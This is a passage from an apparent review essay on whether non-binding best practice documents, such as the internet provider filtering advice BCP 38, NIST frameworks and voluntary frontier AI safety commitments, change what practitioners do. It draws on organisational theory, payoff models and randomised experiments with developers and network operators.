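# Do Non-Binding Best Practice Documents Change What Technical Practitioners Do?

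## What these documents are and what would count as a change in behaviour

Best practice documents are published texts that recommend how technical work should be done. Standards bodies, international organisations, governments and companies write them for engineers, network operators and AI developers. Many are non-binding, meaning that the law itself sets no penalty for ignoring them. One long-standing example deals with forged sender addresses. The sending computer fills in the sender address on every packet of internet traffic, so an attacker can flood a victim with connection requests that carry false addresses. The victim's machine reserves memory for replies that never arrive, and slows down or crashes. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000) urges every internet provider to install a filter that forwards a customer's packet if its sender address belongs to that customer's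 own block and drops it otherwise. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, published the document as BCP 38, but providers are not required to follow it.

The filter, which engineers call source address validation, does little for the network that deploys it. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues point out in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (2019) that it stops a provider's own customers from sending forged traffic but leaves the provider as exposed as before to forged traffic from everyone else. That makes BCP 38 a fairly clean test of advice without penalties, because the instruction is clear and the networks that do the work mostly benefit others. Some networks filter and some still do not. To judge whether the document changed anything, one has to know not only how many networks filter, but also what counts as following it and what the same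 networks would have done if nobody had written it.

### The main families of document

BCP stands for Best Current Practice, a series that the IETF publishes alongside its technical standards. Bradner (1996), in *Internet Standards Process*, defined it as a way for the IETF community to ratify its best current thinking on how to perform some operation. A draft goes to a public mailing list for comment, and the IETF's steering group approves it. The usual readers run networks. Bradner addressed them because the internet consists of many networks whose owners have different goals and rules but still need some common guidelines. Following a BCP generally means doing what it describes in full and at once. Internet protocols are voluntary too, and Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, a draft replacement for the 1996 rules, describe the whole internet as resting on "voluntary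 adherence". But a network must implement the basic protocols correctly to exchange traffic with its neighbours, whereas it can ignore BCP 38 and still work perfectly well.

The Best Practice Forums have a similar name but a different purpose. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy, started them in 2014 as open working groups that collect case studies and publish a report. In its guidelines, the IGF (2020) gave their objective as gathering existing good practices and flagging difficulties, and expressly excluded developing new practices. The forums set no standards, and they write for a very wide readership (policymakers, standards bodies, businesses and the public). Because a report compiles other people's experience, "following" one may mean borrowing an idea from it. According to the IGF's *Best Practice Forums* page, the forums ran as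 a separate stream until 2026, when the IGF merged them into its Policy Networks.

Governments wrote the OECD AI Principles. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and the principles are part of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2023 and 2024). Five principles address "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in building, deploying or operating an AI system, and five further recommendations address governments. An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but it is a political commitment, and the governments adhering to it are expected to do their best to follow it. Awkwardly, companies would have to do much of the work that governments have promised. The wording is also looser than BCP 38's. For instance, AI actors should ensure that others can trace a system's datasets and decisions, "appropriate to the context", and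 two competent engineers could disagree about whether a given system meets that requirement.

In voluntary frontier AI commitments, the companies themselves make the promises. Sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, originally signed the commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company will do if it reaches one. In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. Following the commitments therefore requires a company to publish a framework and then obey it, but outsiders can readily check only whether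 it has published one. Later commitments have covered different things. Fortune (2026) reported that the New Delhi commitments of February 2026 have two core parts. According to TIME, they stress sharing data on how people use AI and do not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate governments on AI risk.

Security frameworks come from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator. NIST (2024) wrote version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework mainly for the people who lead an organisation's security programme. It lists desirable outcomes under six headings, from governance to recovery after an attack, and leaves the choice of actions to the reader. An organisation can follow it by writing a Current Profile (what it achieves now) and a Target Profile (what it wants to achieve), and then closing the gap. NIST declines to certify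 anyone's use of the framework and leaves each user to decide how to measure whether it works, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A companion text for AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (NIST, 2023), is also voluntary. The White House told NIST in a July 2025 plan to remove the AI framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and NIST is now revising it. A study of who follows the AI framework therefore needs to specify the version.

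### Five stages of uptake

Uptake means any movement from knowing a document to acting on it. Much disagreement about whether guidance "works" comes from people looking at different parts of this process. Five stages should be distinguished, each with something a researcher could count.

1. Awareness: practitioners know that the document exists and roughly what it recommends. A survey can measure the share of network engineers who pick BCP 38's advice out of a list. (Recognising the name is a weaker test.)
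2. Endorsement: an organisation publicly promises to follow the document and so becomes a signatory. The indicator is its name on a published list.
3. Formal adoption: the organisation writes the recommendation into its own rules. A researcher can look for a dated internal policy, or for a published safety framework that contains the thresholds the Seoul text calls for.
4. Implementation: people do the work differently. For BCP 38 the indicator is the share of tested networks that block an outgoing packet with a forged address.
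5. Outcome: the problem itself shrinks. Here one would count attacks per month that use forged addresses.

Implementation is normally the hard part to observe, but for BCP 38 it is unusually visible. Luckie and colleagues work on the Spoofer project, which gives volunteers a small program to run on their own computers. The program sends packets with forged sender addresses to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, no network along the way filtered them, and the project doesn't have to rely on what operators report. Volunteers are not spread evenly across the world's networks, so the project has to examine how well its sample represents the rest. Even so, most fields have no method as good. Outsiders cannot, for example, run a comparable test on an AI company's risk assessment.

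A document can be widely adopted on paper without being implemented. Take MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security), a voluntary programme that the Internet Society began to build in 2014. Its member networks promise to take a list of security actions, including source address validation. Every network in a country could join while every router there went on forwarding packets with forged source addresses. Similarly, an AI company could publish its safety framework on time, with all the right headings, and then test its next model exactly as it tested the last one. A finished NIST Target Profile is good evidence of formal adoption but not of implementation, and even a Current Profile may list outcomes that the organisation is only "attempting to achieve".

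A document can also change practice without changing the outcome. An attacker needs only one unfiltered network, so thousands of providers could install the filter while the monthly count of attacks stayed flat. Ferguson and Senie also conceded that an attacker behind a filter can still forge the address of a neighbour in the same permitted block. Other indicators measure only what happens before the first stage. The IGF's 2020 guidelines suggest judging a completed Best Practice Forum by such things as whether it held at least three open online meetings, how many people subscribed to its mailing list and whether it published a final report. A forum could do well on all of these even if no network operator had heard of it.

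Not everyone passes through the stages in order. An engineer who buys a router that filters by default has implemented BCP 38, possibly without knowing it exists.

Researchers who study organisations use "decoupling" for the gap between stated policy and daily work, and also for the gap between that work and its intended result. "Symbolic compliance" is narrower. It means that an organisation endorses a document, or produces the paperwork it calls for, without changing the underlying practice. Sometimes this is done in bad faith, but a policy team may also write a sincere commitment that never reaches the engineers, or reaches them with no time or budget attached. These cases look the same from outside because only the paperwork changes in each.

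### What would have happened anyway

Suppose that 40 out of 100 networks filter forged traffic in the year a document appears, and 60 do so five years later. The document may have caused only part of that increase. Over those five years, router makers may have made filtering easier, or a frightening attack may have made the news, and perhaps 55 networks would have been filtering by then without the document. In that case, the document's effect is 5 networks. What the same people would have done had the document not existed is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because the document did exist, so every study design is a way of estimating it.

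The effect of best practice documents is harder to estimate than usual because they often record what good practitioners already do. Ferguson and Senie noted in 2000 that some providers had already begun to filter. The Best Practice Forums deliberately collected existing practices. The Seoul signatories promised something new, but they also affirmed a commitment to "current best practices", which include having people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Some readers therefore already comply on the day such a document appears, and counting everyone who complies would overstate its effect.

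Comparing those who joined with those who did not looks like a way out, since both groups live through the same five years. The difficulty is that organisations choose whether to join, and the careful ones may be keener. A difference between joiners and non-joiners that existed before anyone joined is a selection effect. For a simple comparison the arithmetic is:

observed gap = effect of joining on the joiners + gap that would have existed anyway

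Suppose 80% of joiners filter and 50% of non-joiners do. If 75% of the joiners would have filtered without joining, then joining accounts for 5 points of the 30-point difference, and selection accounts for the other 25. The bias can also run the other way. If networks with bad records join to repair their reputations, the comparison will make an effective programme look ineffective. Separating the effect of joining from selection requires more than the final figures. One also needs to know how the two groups behaved beforehand, or have some reason to think that chance decided who joined.

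Anyone can read a published document, including people who have not signed it. Comparing signatories with non-signatories therefore estimates the effect of signing, and any influence the text had on both groups cancels out.

### Direct and indirect effects

A document's simplest effect is direct: an engineer reads it and changes a configuration. Most practitioners read few such documents, but the guidance can also reach them through someone who has. An employer may turn it into an internal rule, or a manufacturer may build it into a product. Ferguson and Senie, for example, suggested that dial-up servers should check source addresses automatically, and had heard that some vendors were starting to do this. Buyers can also pass guidance on. NIST reports that some companies require its Cybersecurity Framework of their customers or within their supply chain, so a small supplier may first encounter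 a voluntary framework as a contract requirement.

Law is the last of these routes, and its effects are the most confusing to attribute. A US executive order of 2017 made NIST's framework mandatory for federal agencies but left it voluntary for most other organisations. If agencies changed what they did after 2017, the order deserves at least some of the credit, but it could hardly have taken that form if NIST had not already written the framework. A study that measures only whether practitioners have read a document will miss all these routes and understate its influence, but crediting the document with every later change in practice will overstate what advice can do without enforcement.

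No single kind of study sees all five stages, and each leaves a different doubt standing.

| Study design | What researchers do | Stages it can observe | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Give guidance to some people at random and compare their work with that of the rest | Implementation, usually over a short period | Whether people act the same way in their ordinary jobs |
| Direct measurement | Test networks or websites from outside | Implementation, sometimes outcome | What caused any change |
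| Joiners against non-joiners | Compare the practice of signatories with that of others | Implementation, sometimes outcome | Selection effect |
| Before-and-after studies | Follow the same organisations across a date, such as the day guidance became a requirement | Formal adoption, implementation, outcome | What else changed at the same time |
| Audits | Check published documents and conduct against a promise | Formal adoption; implementation where evidence is public | Symbolic compliance out of public view |
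| Official monitoring | Collect reports from governments or organisers | Endorsement, formal adoption | Whether those reporting flatter themselves |
| Surveys and interviews | Ask practitioners what they know and do | Awareness; later stages only as people report them | Faulty memory and the wish to look good |

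## Theories of why guidance without penalties works or fails

A document without penalties does not change how much time, effort or money the work takes. It can change what people do only by affecting what they know, what they expect of one another, or what someone else will give or refuse them. It can do this in at least five ways, each of which works only under certain conditions.

### Five routes from text to practice

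The simplest way guidance can work is by teaching readers something they didn't know. An engineer who has never thought about forged sender addresses reads BCP 38, learns how to set up a filter, and installs one. This works only where ignorance was the obstacle, so a second document doesn't help an engineer who already knows about filtering but has no time for it.

A document can also help people settle on one of several equally good options. Suppose security teams want a common format for sending each other reports of attacks. They don't much mind which format it is, as long as the others use it too. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, examine non-binding agreements between governments. They argue that in simple cases like this, any way of establishing a "focal point" (an option that everyone expects everyone else to choose) will produce compliance, so penalties would add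 nothing. But if two standards bodies recommend rival formats, there is no single focal point, and the teams may be little closer to agreeing on one.

Reputation is a third possibility. A network that joins a programme such as MANRS might attract customers or find other networks more willing to connect with it, but only if outsiders care about the practice and can check it. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) point out in *SAVing the Internet* that customers and other networks often can't see whether a provider filters forged traffic, so the provider gets no credit for filtering and loses little by not doing it. A membership list helps outsiders tell which networks follow the practice only if the organisers remove members that don't.

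Courts, insurers and buyers may treat a non-binding document as the standard of care, meaning the level of caution they expect of a competent organisation. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a founding paper in the sociology of organisations, gives the example of large employers that provided no medical facilities for their workers. Insurers and courts came to see them as negligent, and the employers paid for it in premiums and legal liability. But the paper also notes that a firm needs "No Smoking" signs to avoid a charge of negligence, regardless of whether anyone enforces them. An insurer that wants to change practice therefore has to check that firms enforce their rules.

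Finally, people may follow a document because they think competent members of their profession do. Meyer and Rowan noted that society controls professionals through schooling and licensing as well as by inspecting their results. An engineer who learned in a first job that good network operators filter may keep doing it when nobody is watching. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, describe constructivist legal scholars, who expect non-binding texts to work in much the same way, through persuasion and learning that change what people see as their interests. This mechanism requires a community that has already adopted the practice and whose good opinion the reader values. Assessing the risks of advanced AI models is a much younger job than running a network, so the people who do it may not yet have settled norms to follow.

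### A payoff example

Some practices need much less help from these routes than others. Suppose ten networks are each deciding whether to adopt the common format for attack reports. A network that adopts loses 3 units and gains 1 unit for every other network that adopts, since the format is useful only for exchanging reports with others who use it. If *k* other networks adopt, an adopter ends up with *k* − 3 units, and a network that stays out gets 0.

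The numbers stay the same but the beneficiaries change if the practice is a filter against forged traffic. An adopter still loses 3 units, but its filter gives 1 unit to each of the nine other networks, whether or not they filter. With *k* other adopters, a network still gets *k* − 3 if it filters, but it gets *k* if it doesn't.

| Other networks that adopt | Adopting (format or filter) | Abstaining from the format | Abstaining from the filter |
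|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

No network wants to adopt the format first, so all ten could stay at a payoff of 0 indefinitely. But if a guidance document convinces each network that at least four others will adopt, all ten adopt and get 6 each. They then keep using the format without any enforcement, because a network that stopped would drop from 6 to 0.

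With the filter, all ten networks would again get 6 units each if everyone filtered and 0 if nobody did. But whatever the others do, each network is 3 units better off not filtering. A network that reads the document and fully believes it therefore still gains by ignoring it.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on a third party and that the market price leaves out. Source address validation has a large one. Lone and colleagues explain that the operator either maintains a list of permitted addresses by hand or has its routers check each address against their routing tables, which can require better hardware. In return the operator avoids the expense of carrying forged packets, but most respondents to a survey they cite said that such packets were only a small fraction of their traffic. An attacker can also manage with one unfiltered network, so even a public-spirited operator might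 wonder what one more filter would achieve.

Many networks filter, although these payoffs predict that none would. Lone and colleagues report that 22% of the networks in the Spoofer project's data failed to filter, and they find it remarkable that a sizeable portion comply. (The true share of non-filterers may be higher, because networks that neglect the problem are also less likely to take the test.) The payoffs must be missing something. Operators may care about other people. If a network values each unit of benefit to others at *w* units of its own, filtering is worth 9*w* − 3 to it, which is positive once *w* exceeds one third. A router maker could reduce the cost from 3 to nearly nothing. A customer might offer a contract worth more than 3 units to networks that filter. Reputation, liability and professional pride would also have to work by changing the payoffs, which knowledge alone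 doesn't do.

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can also encourage good conduct by making their own depend on the other's. Guzman and Meyer give the example of SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified. President Reagan announced that the United States would abide by it for as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides voluntarily followed its rules for several years. Network operators would struggle to do the same, because there are more than 60,000 networks, most operators can't see which others filter, and one that stopped filtering in protest would expose everyone else, including those that had kept filtering.

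### Why states and companies choose soft law

Governments and companies often choose "soft law" over binding rules with fines, although such a rule would be the obvious remedy for the filter problem. Explanations of this choice usually start from a 2000 article by the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. In Shaffer and Pollack's account of the article, rules vary in three ways: how strongly they oblige, how precise they are, and how much power they give a third party to interpret and enforce them. Soft law is weak in at least one of these respects. BCP 38, for example, is precise but not binding.

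Negotiators have good reasons to choose soft law. They bargain longer and harder over a text that someone could enforce against them, and a binding agreement is difficult to revise when the facts change. Governments also dislike giving up control in sensitive areas. Companies and technical bodies can take part directly in soft arrangements, whereas treaties are made by states. Abbott and Snidal accepted that soft law is sometimes a "way station" to harder law, but thought it often preferable in its own right.

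Guzman and Meyer argue that binding law gives governments a stronger reason to comply, because breaking it does more harm to their reputation and provokes more retaliation. But what the violator loses is largely wasted, since the injured party doesn't receive it. Two governments might therefore sensibly choose a weaker agreement and accept more violations, because each violation causes a smaller loss. If that is why they chose it, they accepted some non-compliance when they made the agreement.

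Soft law may still achieve as much as binding law because, its defenders argue, parties promise more when they needn't fear enforcement. Shaffer and Pollack use the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means only that behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. A promise to do what everyone already does gets perfect compliance but has no effect. If ten companies promise something difficult, and only four do it but wouldn't have done it otherwise, compliance is 40% but the promise has changed what four companies do.

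Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments sometimes promote non-binding texts to undermine binding law they dislike. Their example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, question the usual assumption that policymakers who promote a practice want organisations to carry it out. Some may expect only a show of adoption.

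### Adoption for show

In their classic account, Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because outsiders regard them as proper. Earlier theorists had assumed that these structures exist to coordinate work, but researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding rules that staff broke and decisions that nobody implemented. Meyer and Rowan called the shared beliefs behind the structures "myths". For example, people take it for granted that a responsible organisation has a safety department, whatever that department achieves. Having one gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings money, trust and a better chance of survival.

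In one of their examples, firms commission econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them as proof that they acted prudently. The example applies easily to technical risk assessments.

An adopted policy is too general to fit every particular task, so enforcing it to the letter might slow everyone down, but the organisation would lose legitimacy if it openly dropped the policy. Managers can avoid this choice by decoupling, which means keeping the policy but leaving staff to do whatever works. This arrangement lasts only while nobody looks closely, so Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to keep inspection to a minimum. They expected outsiders to go along with this too, as when an accrediting agency accepts credentials at face value.

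An organisation can more easily adopt guidance on paper without following it when outsiders cannot readily check what it produces. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers and governments can inspect a car, but find it harder to show that a high school graduate was poorly taught. Similarly, outsiders can more easily test whether a network filters forged traffic than judge an AI company's internal risk assessment.

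Decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, can happen without anyone planning it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice could be intentional or could emerge without intent.

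Decoupling can occur between policy and practice, or between the work and its intended result. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that the second kind has become more common and matters more. An AI company could run every test in its safety framework and still miss a dangerous capability because the tests didn't measure it. Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to grow more complicated, reform themselves perpetually, and often divert resources from their main goals.

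In the systematic review *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) argue that closer monitoring pushes organisations to carry out policies they had adopted for show. This narrows the gap between policy and practice but may expose the gap between means and ends. They cite a research consortium whose partners put substantial resources into a joint project and still missed its goal, and the UK police, whose adoption of part-time working produced only a marginal increase in part-time posts. The police case could just as well be a policy that units hardly implemented, so the two kinds of decoupling can be hard to tell apart in practice.

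### How symbolic adoption can become real

An insincere promise can still create pressure to keep it. Suppose an AI company publishes a safety framework to meet a summit deadline and intends to change nothing. Whoever writes the framework then has a job whose importance depends on other people taking the framework seriously. The company also has written thresholds, and perhaps test results on file. When the next model is ready, a colleague asks whether the tests have been run, and a journalist asks to see the results. Skipping the tests is now more awkward than it was before the company published the framework, even if its leaders are no more sincere.

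Meyer and Rowan made part of this argument, although readers mostly remember them for their scepticism. They wrote that people who commit themselves to an organisation's public face also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". They described the resulting good faith as "in no way fraudulent" and took no position on whether decoupled organisations do more harm than good. They also thought that failing to adopt accepted structures strengthens an organisation's dissidents. Adopting those structures could help dissidents too, since an engineer who wants more testing can quote the company's own policy.

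The evidence for this reply is suggestive but limited. In Jabbouri and colleagues' account, organisations do work harder to implement policies they first adopted symbolically, but outside monitoring drives the change. That supports a conditional version of the argument, in which a paper promise gives outsiders something to hold an organisation to but works only if they do so. Researchers can't settle the matter by counting new staff and records, because Meyer and Rowan's ceremonial safety departments had staff too, and the growing complexity that Bromley and Powell describe would look much like real implementation from outside. They would have to follow the same organisations for years and measure the practice itself.

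### Six predictions

These theories disagree about enough for evidence to count against some of them.

1. Practices that pay their adopters, or that help them work with others, should spread without enforcement. Practices that mainly benefit outsiders should stall well short of everyone, even among people who know about them. If filtering became nearly universal on advice alone, with no change in its cost or rewards, the payoff account would be in trouble.
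2. Giving people a document should change their work when they lacked the knowledge in it. Reminding people who already know should do little, unless the reminder also makes the work easier or comes from someone whose opinion matters to them.
3. Joining a voluntary programme should improve practice where outsiders can check members and organisers expel those who fail. Where neither holds, any lead that members have should date mostly from before they joined. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, is a much-studied case.
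4. Uptake should rise sharply when a buyer, insurer or regulator starts to require a document, even if its wording stays the same. If Bromley and Powell are right, results will often improve less than compliance does.
5. Organisations should keep the promises that outsiders can see more often than the ones they can't. AI companies, for instance, should be better at publishing safety frameworks than at obeying them.
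6. If symbolic adoption tends to become real, organisations that signed up only on paper should later improve faster than similar organisations that never signed, particularly where monitoring has increased. If Meyer and Rowan's sceptical account is the better guide, the gap between policy and practice should persist for as long as nobody inspects the work.

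## Randomised and controlled experiments

A randomised experiment avoids the selection effect by assigning the guidance at random. The people who receive it are then, on average, no keener or more careful than those who don't, so a later difference between the two groups comes from either the guidance or chance.

Experimenters cannot randomise whether a document exists. BCP 38, for example, has been public since 2000, so an experimenter twenty years later could only choose which operators to remind of it. The experiments therefore test narrower interventions: showing people a text, explaining a technique, telling people they fall short of a standard, or making good practice part of their paid work. Only the last produced a large change among technical workers.

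### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018. The ACM says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The professionals all had at least five years' experience.

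Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer, then read 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma. Seven came from questions software engineers had posted online, and four from an earlier study of business students. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, they could copy data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office.

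McNamara and colleagues told about half of the participants that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. These participants saw a short version of the code and could open the full text in another tab. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. The groups' responses did not differ statistically significantly on any vignette, among students or professionals. In the hard drive vignette, 27 of the 29 students who saw the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who didn't.

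A score of 32 out of 34 leaves little room for a code to improve it, but other vignettes divided people more evenly and still showed no reliable effect. The students also didn't simply skip the reading. The researchers tracked visits to the web page that held the code, and excluding the two students who had barely looked at it didn't change the result.

The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the code had moved one developer in ten from the worse choice to the better one, the experiment would probably not have detected it. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a single vignette only if the true difference is at least about 27 percentage points. For the students, the figure is about 35 points. Correcting for the use of 11 vignettes raises both figures, because more comparisons make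 it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance.

In one vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code picked the first option, against 50% of those who didn't. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the 11 vignettes. The students' answers were also almost identical in the two groups (45% and 47%), so the difference among professionals is probably due to chance.

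Participants in the comparison group had also just read a sentence saying that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measures what the code's text adds to that sentence, not how the code compares with no mention of ethics.

The participants stated what they would do after a few minutes with the code of ethics, without the managers and deadlines they would face at work. A code might do more for an engineer who already objects to an order and can cite the code when refusing it, but a vignette could not show this benefit, which McNamara and colleagues list for codes in general. McNamara and colleagues also note that earlier experiments outside software had mixed results. Several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code in front of them, and others found no effect. No direct replication with software developers appears to have been published.

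Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, and none of them would have built similar software in the matching vignette. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to build it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that students might learn more from infamous cases than from principles. But knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may already have been more scrupulous.

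### Giving AI engineers a technical white paper

Technical guidance that applies directly to the task at hand should be more likely to change what practitioners do than principles in a code of ethics, which leave a lot to the reader's judgement. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested such guidance. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to build an algorithm that predicts people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. Around four fifths were in a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework. The others were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average.

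The researchers had true test scores for the 20,000 people whose results the algorithms had to predict, so they could measure errors exactly. They could also change only the gender on an application and see whether the prediction changed.

The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups. The control group received training data with a sample selection problem, meaning that the people in the data differed systematically from the people the algorithm would be used on. (For example, an algorithm trained only on people who have jobs may misjudge those who don't.) The second group received data without that problem. The third received the flawed data and a short non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a plainly written white paper on how to correct for sample selection.

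The white paper is the closest thing in this experiment to a best practice document. Most engineers who received it did not follow it, and as a group, its recipients produced worse algorithms than the engineers who received only the reminder. The reminder improved accuracy, though mainly by making predictions less erratic rather than less biased.

Cowgill and colleagues also report that the programmers who understood the technical advice succeeded in reducing bias. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the rest, because the experiment randomised only who received the white paper, and the programmers who understood it may simply have been better engineers. The randomised comparison is between everyone who got the paper and everyone who got the reminder alone, and the group that got the paper did worse.

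That result counts against the simplest theory of how guidance works, which is that people only need to be given the knowledge they lack. The advice was relevant, free of jargon and delivered when it was needed, to people who evidently were not already correcting for the problem. Perhaps the method took more time than a competitive assignment allowed, or applying it only partly did more harm than not using it.

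Better data helped most. A third of the benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when their data were good. This evidence suggests that an employer would do better to pay for a more representative dataset than to circulate a white paper.

The bootcamp participants had an average of just over a year's work experience, and nobody reviewed their code as a colleague would. The white paper also lacked the authority of a professional body or an employer. The experiment tests whether technical advice works on its own merits, but does not measure how much such authority would add.

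### Telling network operators that they don't filter

Both of those experiments took place in artificial settings. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) measured what the operators of real networks did. It reports the first randomised trial of ways to persuade operators to filter forged traffic, as BCP 38 recommends.

They first had to find networks without filters, which they did from outside by exploiting misconfigured devices inside them. When asked to look up a web address, these devices pass the request along without replacing the sender's address with their own. The forwarded packet carries an address that doesn't belong to the network it is leaving, so if it gets out, that part of the network has no working filter. Weekly internet scans found 2,320 operators in 118 countries with at least one such gap.

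Lone and colleagues varied who sent the notices and what they said. Some operators received a private email from the researchers. For others, the researchers asked the national computer emergency response team, which coordinates responses to security incidents, to forward the notice. In Brazil, a trusted national organisation, NIC.br, sent the notices itself, in Portuguese. A further group was named in a message to a public mailing list where a region's network operators discuss their work.

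The basic notice explained the gap, linked to evidence of it and pointed to instructions for fixing it. Some versions added the social nudge that 75% of operators worldwide already follow BCP 38. Others appealed to reciprocity, with the message that the recipient suffers fewer attacks because other networks filter, and should "return the favor". The researchers sent the first notices in October 2020, sent a second round in December to recipients who hadn't acted, and kept scanning until the end of February 2021.

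A control group of 345 operators received no message. The table combines the results for private emails and for notices sent through emergency response teams, and excludes the mailing lists.

| Message | Operators | Gap no longer visible | Share | Rate relative to control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 345 | 112 | 32% | |
| Basic notice | 637 | 206 | 32% | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.20) |
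| Notice with reciprocity nudge | 539 | 175 | 32% | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.22) |
| Notice with social nudge | 472 | 150 | 32% | 0.97 (0.80 to 1.19) |

(In a separate comparison of countries, Lone and colleagues give average rates of 54% to 58%, which are hard to reconcile with these counts. They saw no benefit from the notices there either.)

Almost exactly the same share of operators closed the gap, or seemed to, in the control group, which received no emails. Without that group, the emails would have seemed to explain the 206 operators in the second row. The Spoofer project, which had no control group, credited its own emails with raising the rate of repairs by about half.

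"Seemed to" is necessary because a gap can also vanish from the scans when someone switches off or repairs the faulty device. This happens in every group, so it can't create a false difference between them, but it can hide part of a real one. For example, if 30% of the devices disappear anyway and the notices persuade 5% of operators to filter, the notified group would end up only about 3.5 points ahead, because some of those operators would have dropped out of the scans regardless.

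The confidence intervals are also consistent with a modest effect. At the top of the range for the basic notice, about 39% of notified operators would have closed the gap, compared with 32% of the others. The trial is good evidence that a well-made notice does not greatly change behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect.

The public mailing lists came closest to working. In Brazil, the operators named there did better than the control group by about 10%, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). Lone and colleagues give this result little weight because one chance success is quite likely among the dozen such comparisons they ran. Another of the twelve was about as strong in the wrong direction. In a regression across all countries, the repair rate in the mailing-list group was 1.25 times that in the control group, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

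Public naming on the mailing lists was the only treatment that let an operator's peers see the failure, which is a reason to take the result a little more seriously than its p-value alone would justify. Under the reputation theory, BCP 38 lacks this visibility. However, outside Brazil the researchers had to assign whole countries to the mailing lists and the emergency teams, so a few unusual countries could produce a difference. A trial of public naming alone, with many more operators, would be worth running.

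A social nudge also failed in a recent field experiment on programmers. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes how researchers added approving "stars" to new and little-known code repositories and, in a separate test, inflated the download counts of software packages. Neither change affected how often people downloaded the software. Picking a package isn't the same as adopting a security practice, and few people see an obscure repository in the first place. Still, a statistic about what strangers do seems to be a poor substitute for the opinion of colleagues.

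After the trial, Lone and colleagues surveyed the operators. Only 32 replied, less than 2%, and people who answer such surveys are probably more conscientious than those who don't. About 90% of them said they had already known that their network lacked the filter, so most learned nothing new from the notice. Two thirds were personally responsible for filtering, which suggests that the messages reached the right people. When asked why they hadn't acted, 30% cited a lack of technical knowledge, another 30% a lack of time, and 18% concerns about downtime or performance. Some 42% said they planned to filter in future.

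In at least one case, telling an operator about the problem was enough to get it fixed. The operator first insisted that its network was fully compliant. After seeing the measurements, it realised that engineers had left a recently upgraded part of the network unfiltered, and it fixed the gap. This operator already wanted to filter and did not know about the gap. Such operators may be rare among those whose networks still allow forged traffic.

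The effort required seems to have mattered more than wording. Smaller networks repaired the gap sooner, as did networks with fewer border routers, where the filters have to go. So did "stub" networks, which carry no traffic for other networks and can therefore filter more simply. These are correlations, since network size was not randomised, but they fit the payoff account.

These results do not measure the effect of BCP 38 itself, because the document had been available to the control group for two decades too. The researchers also deliberately recruited networks that still had a gap in their filtering. Even if BCP 38 had persuaded most of the world's operators to filter before 2020, the trial would have excluded those operators and could have produced the same results by testing reminders on the rest.

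### Asking for secure password storage

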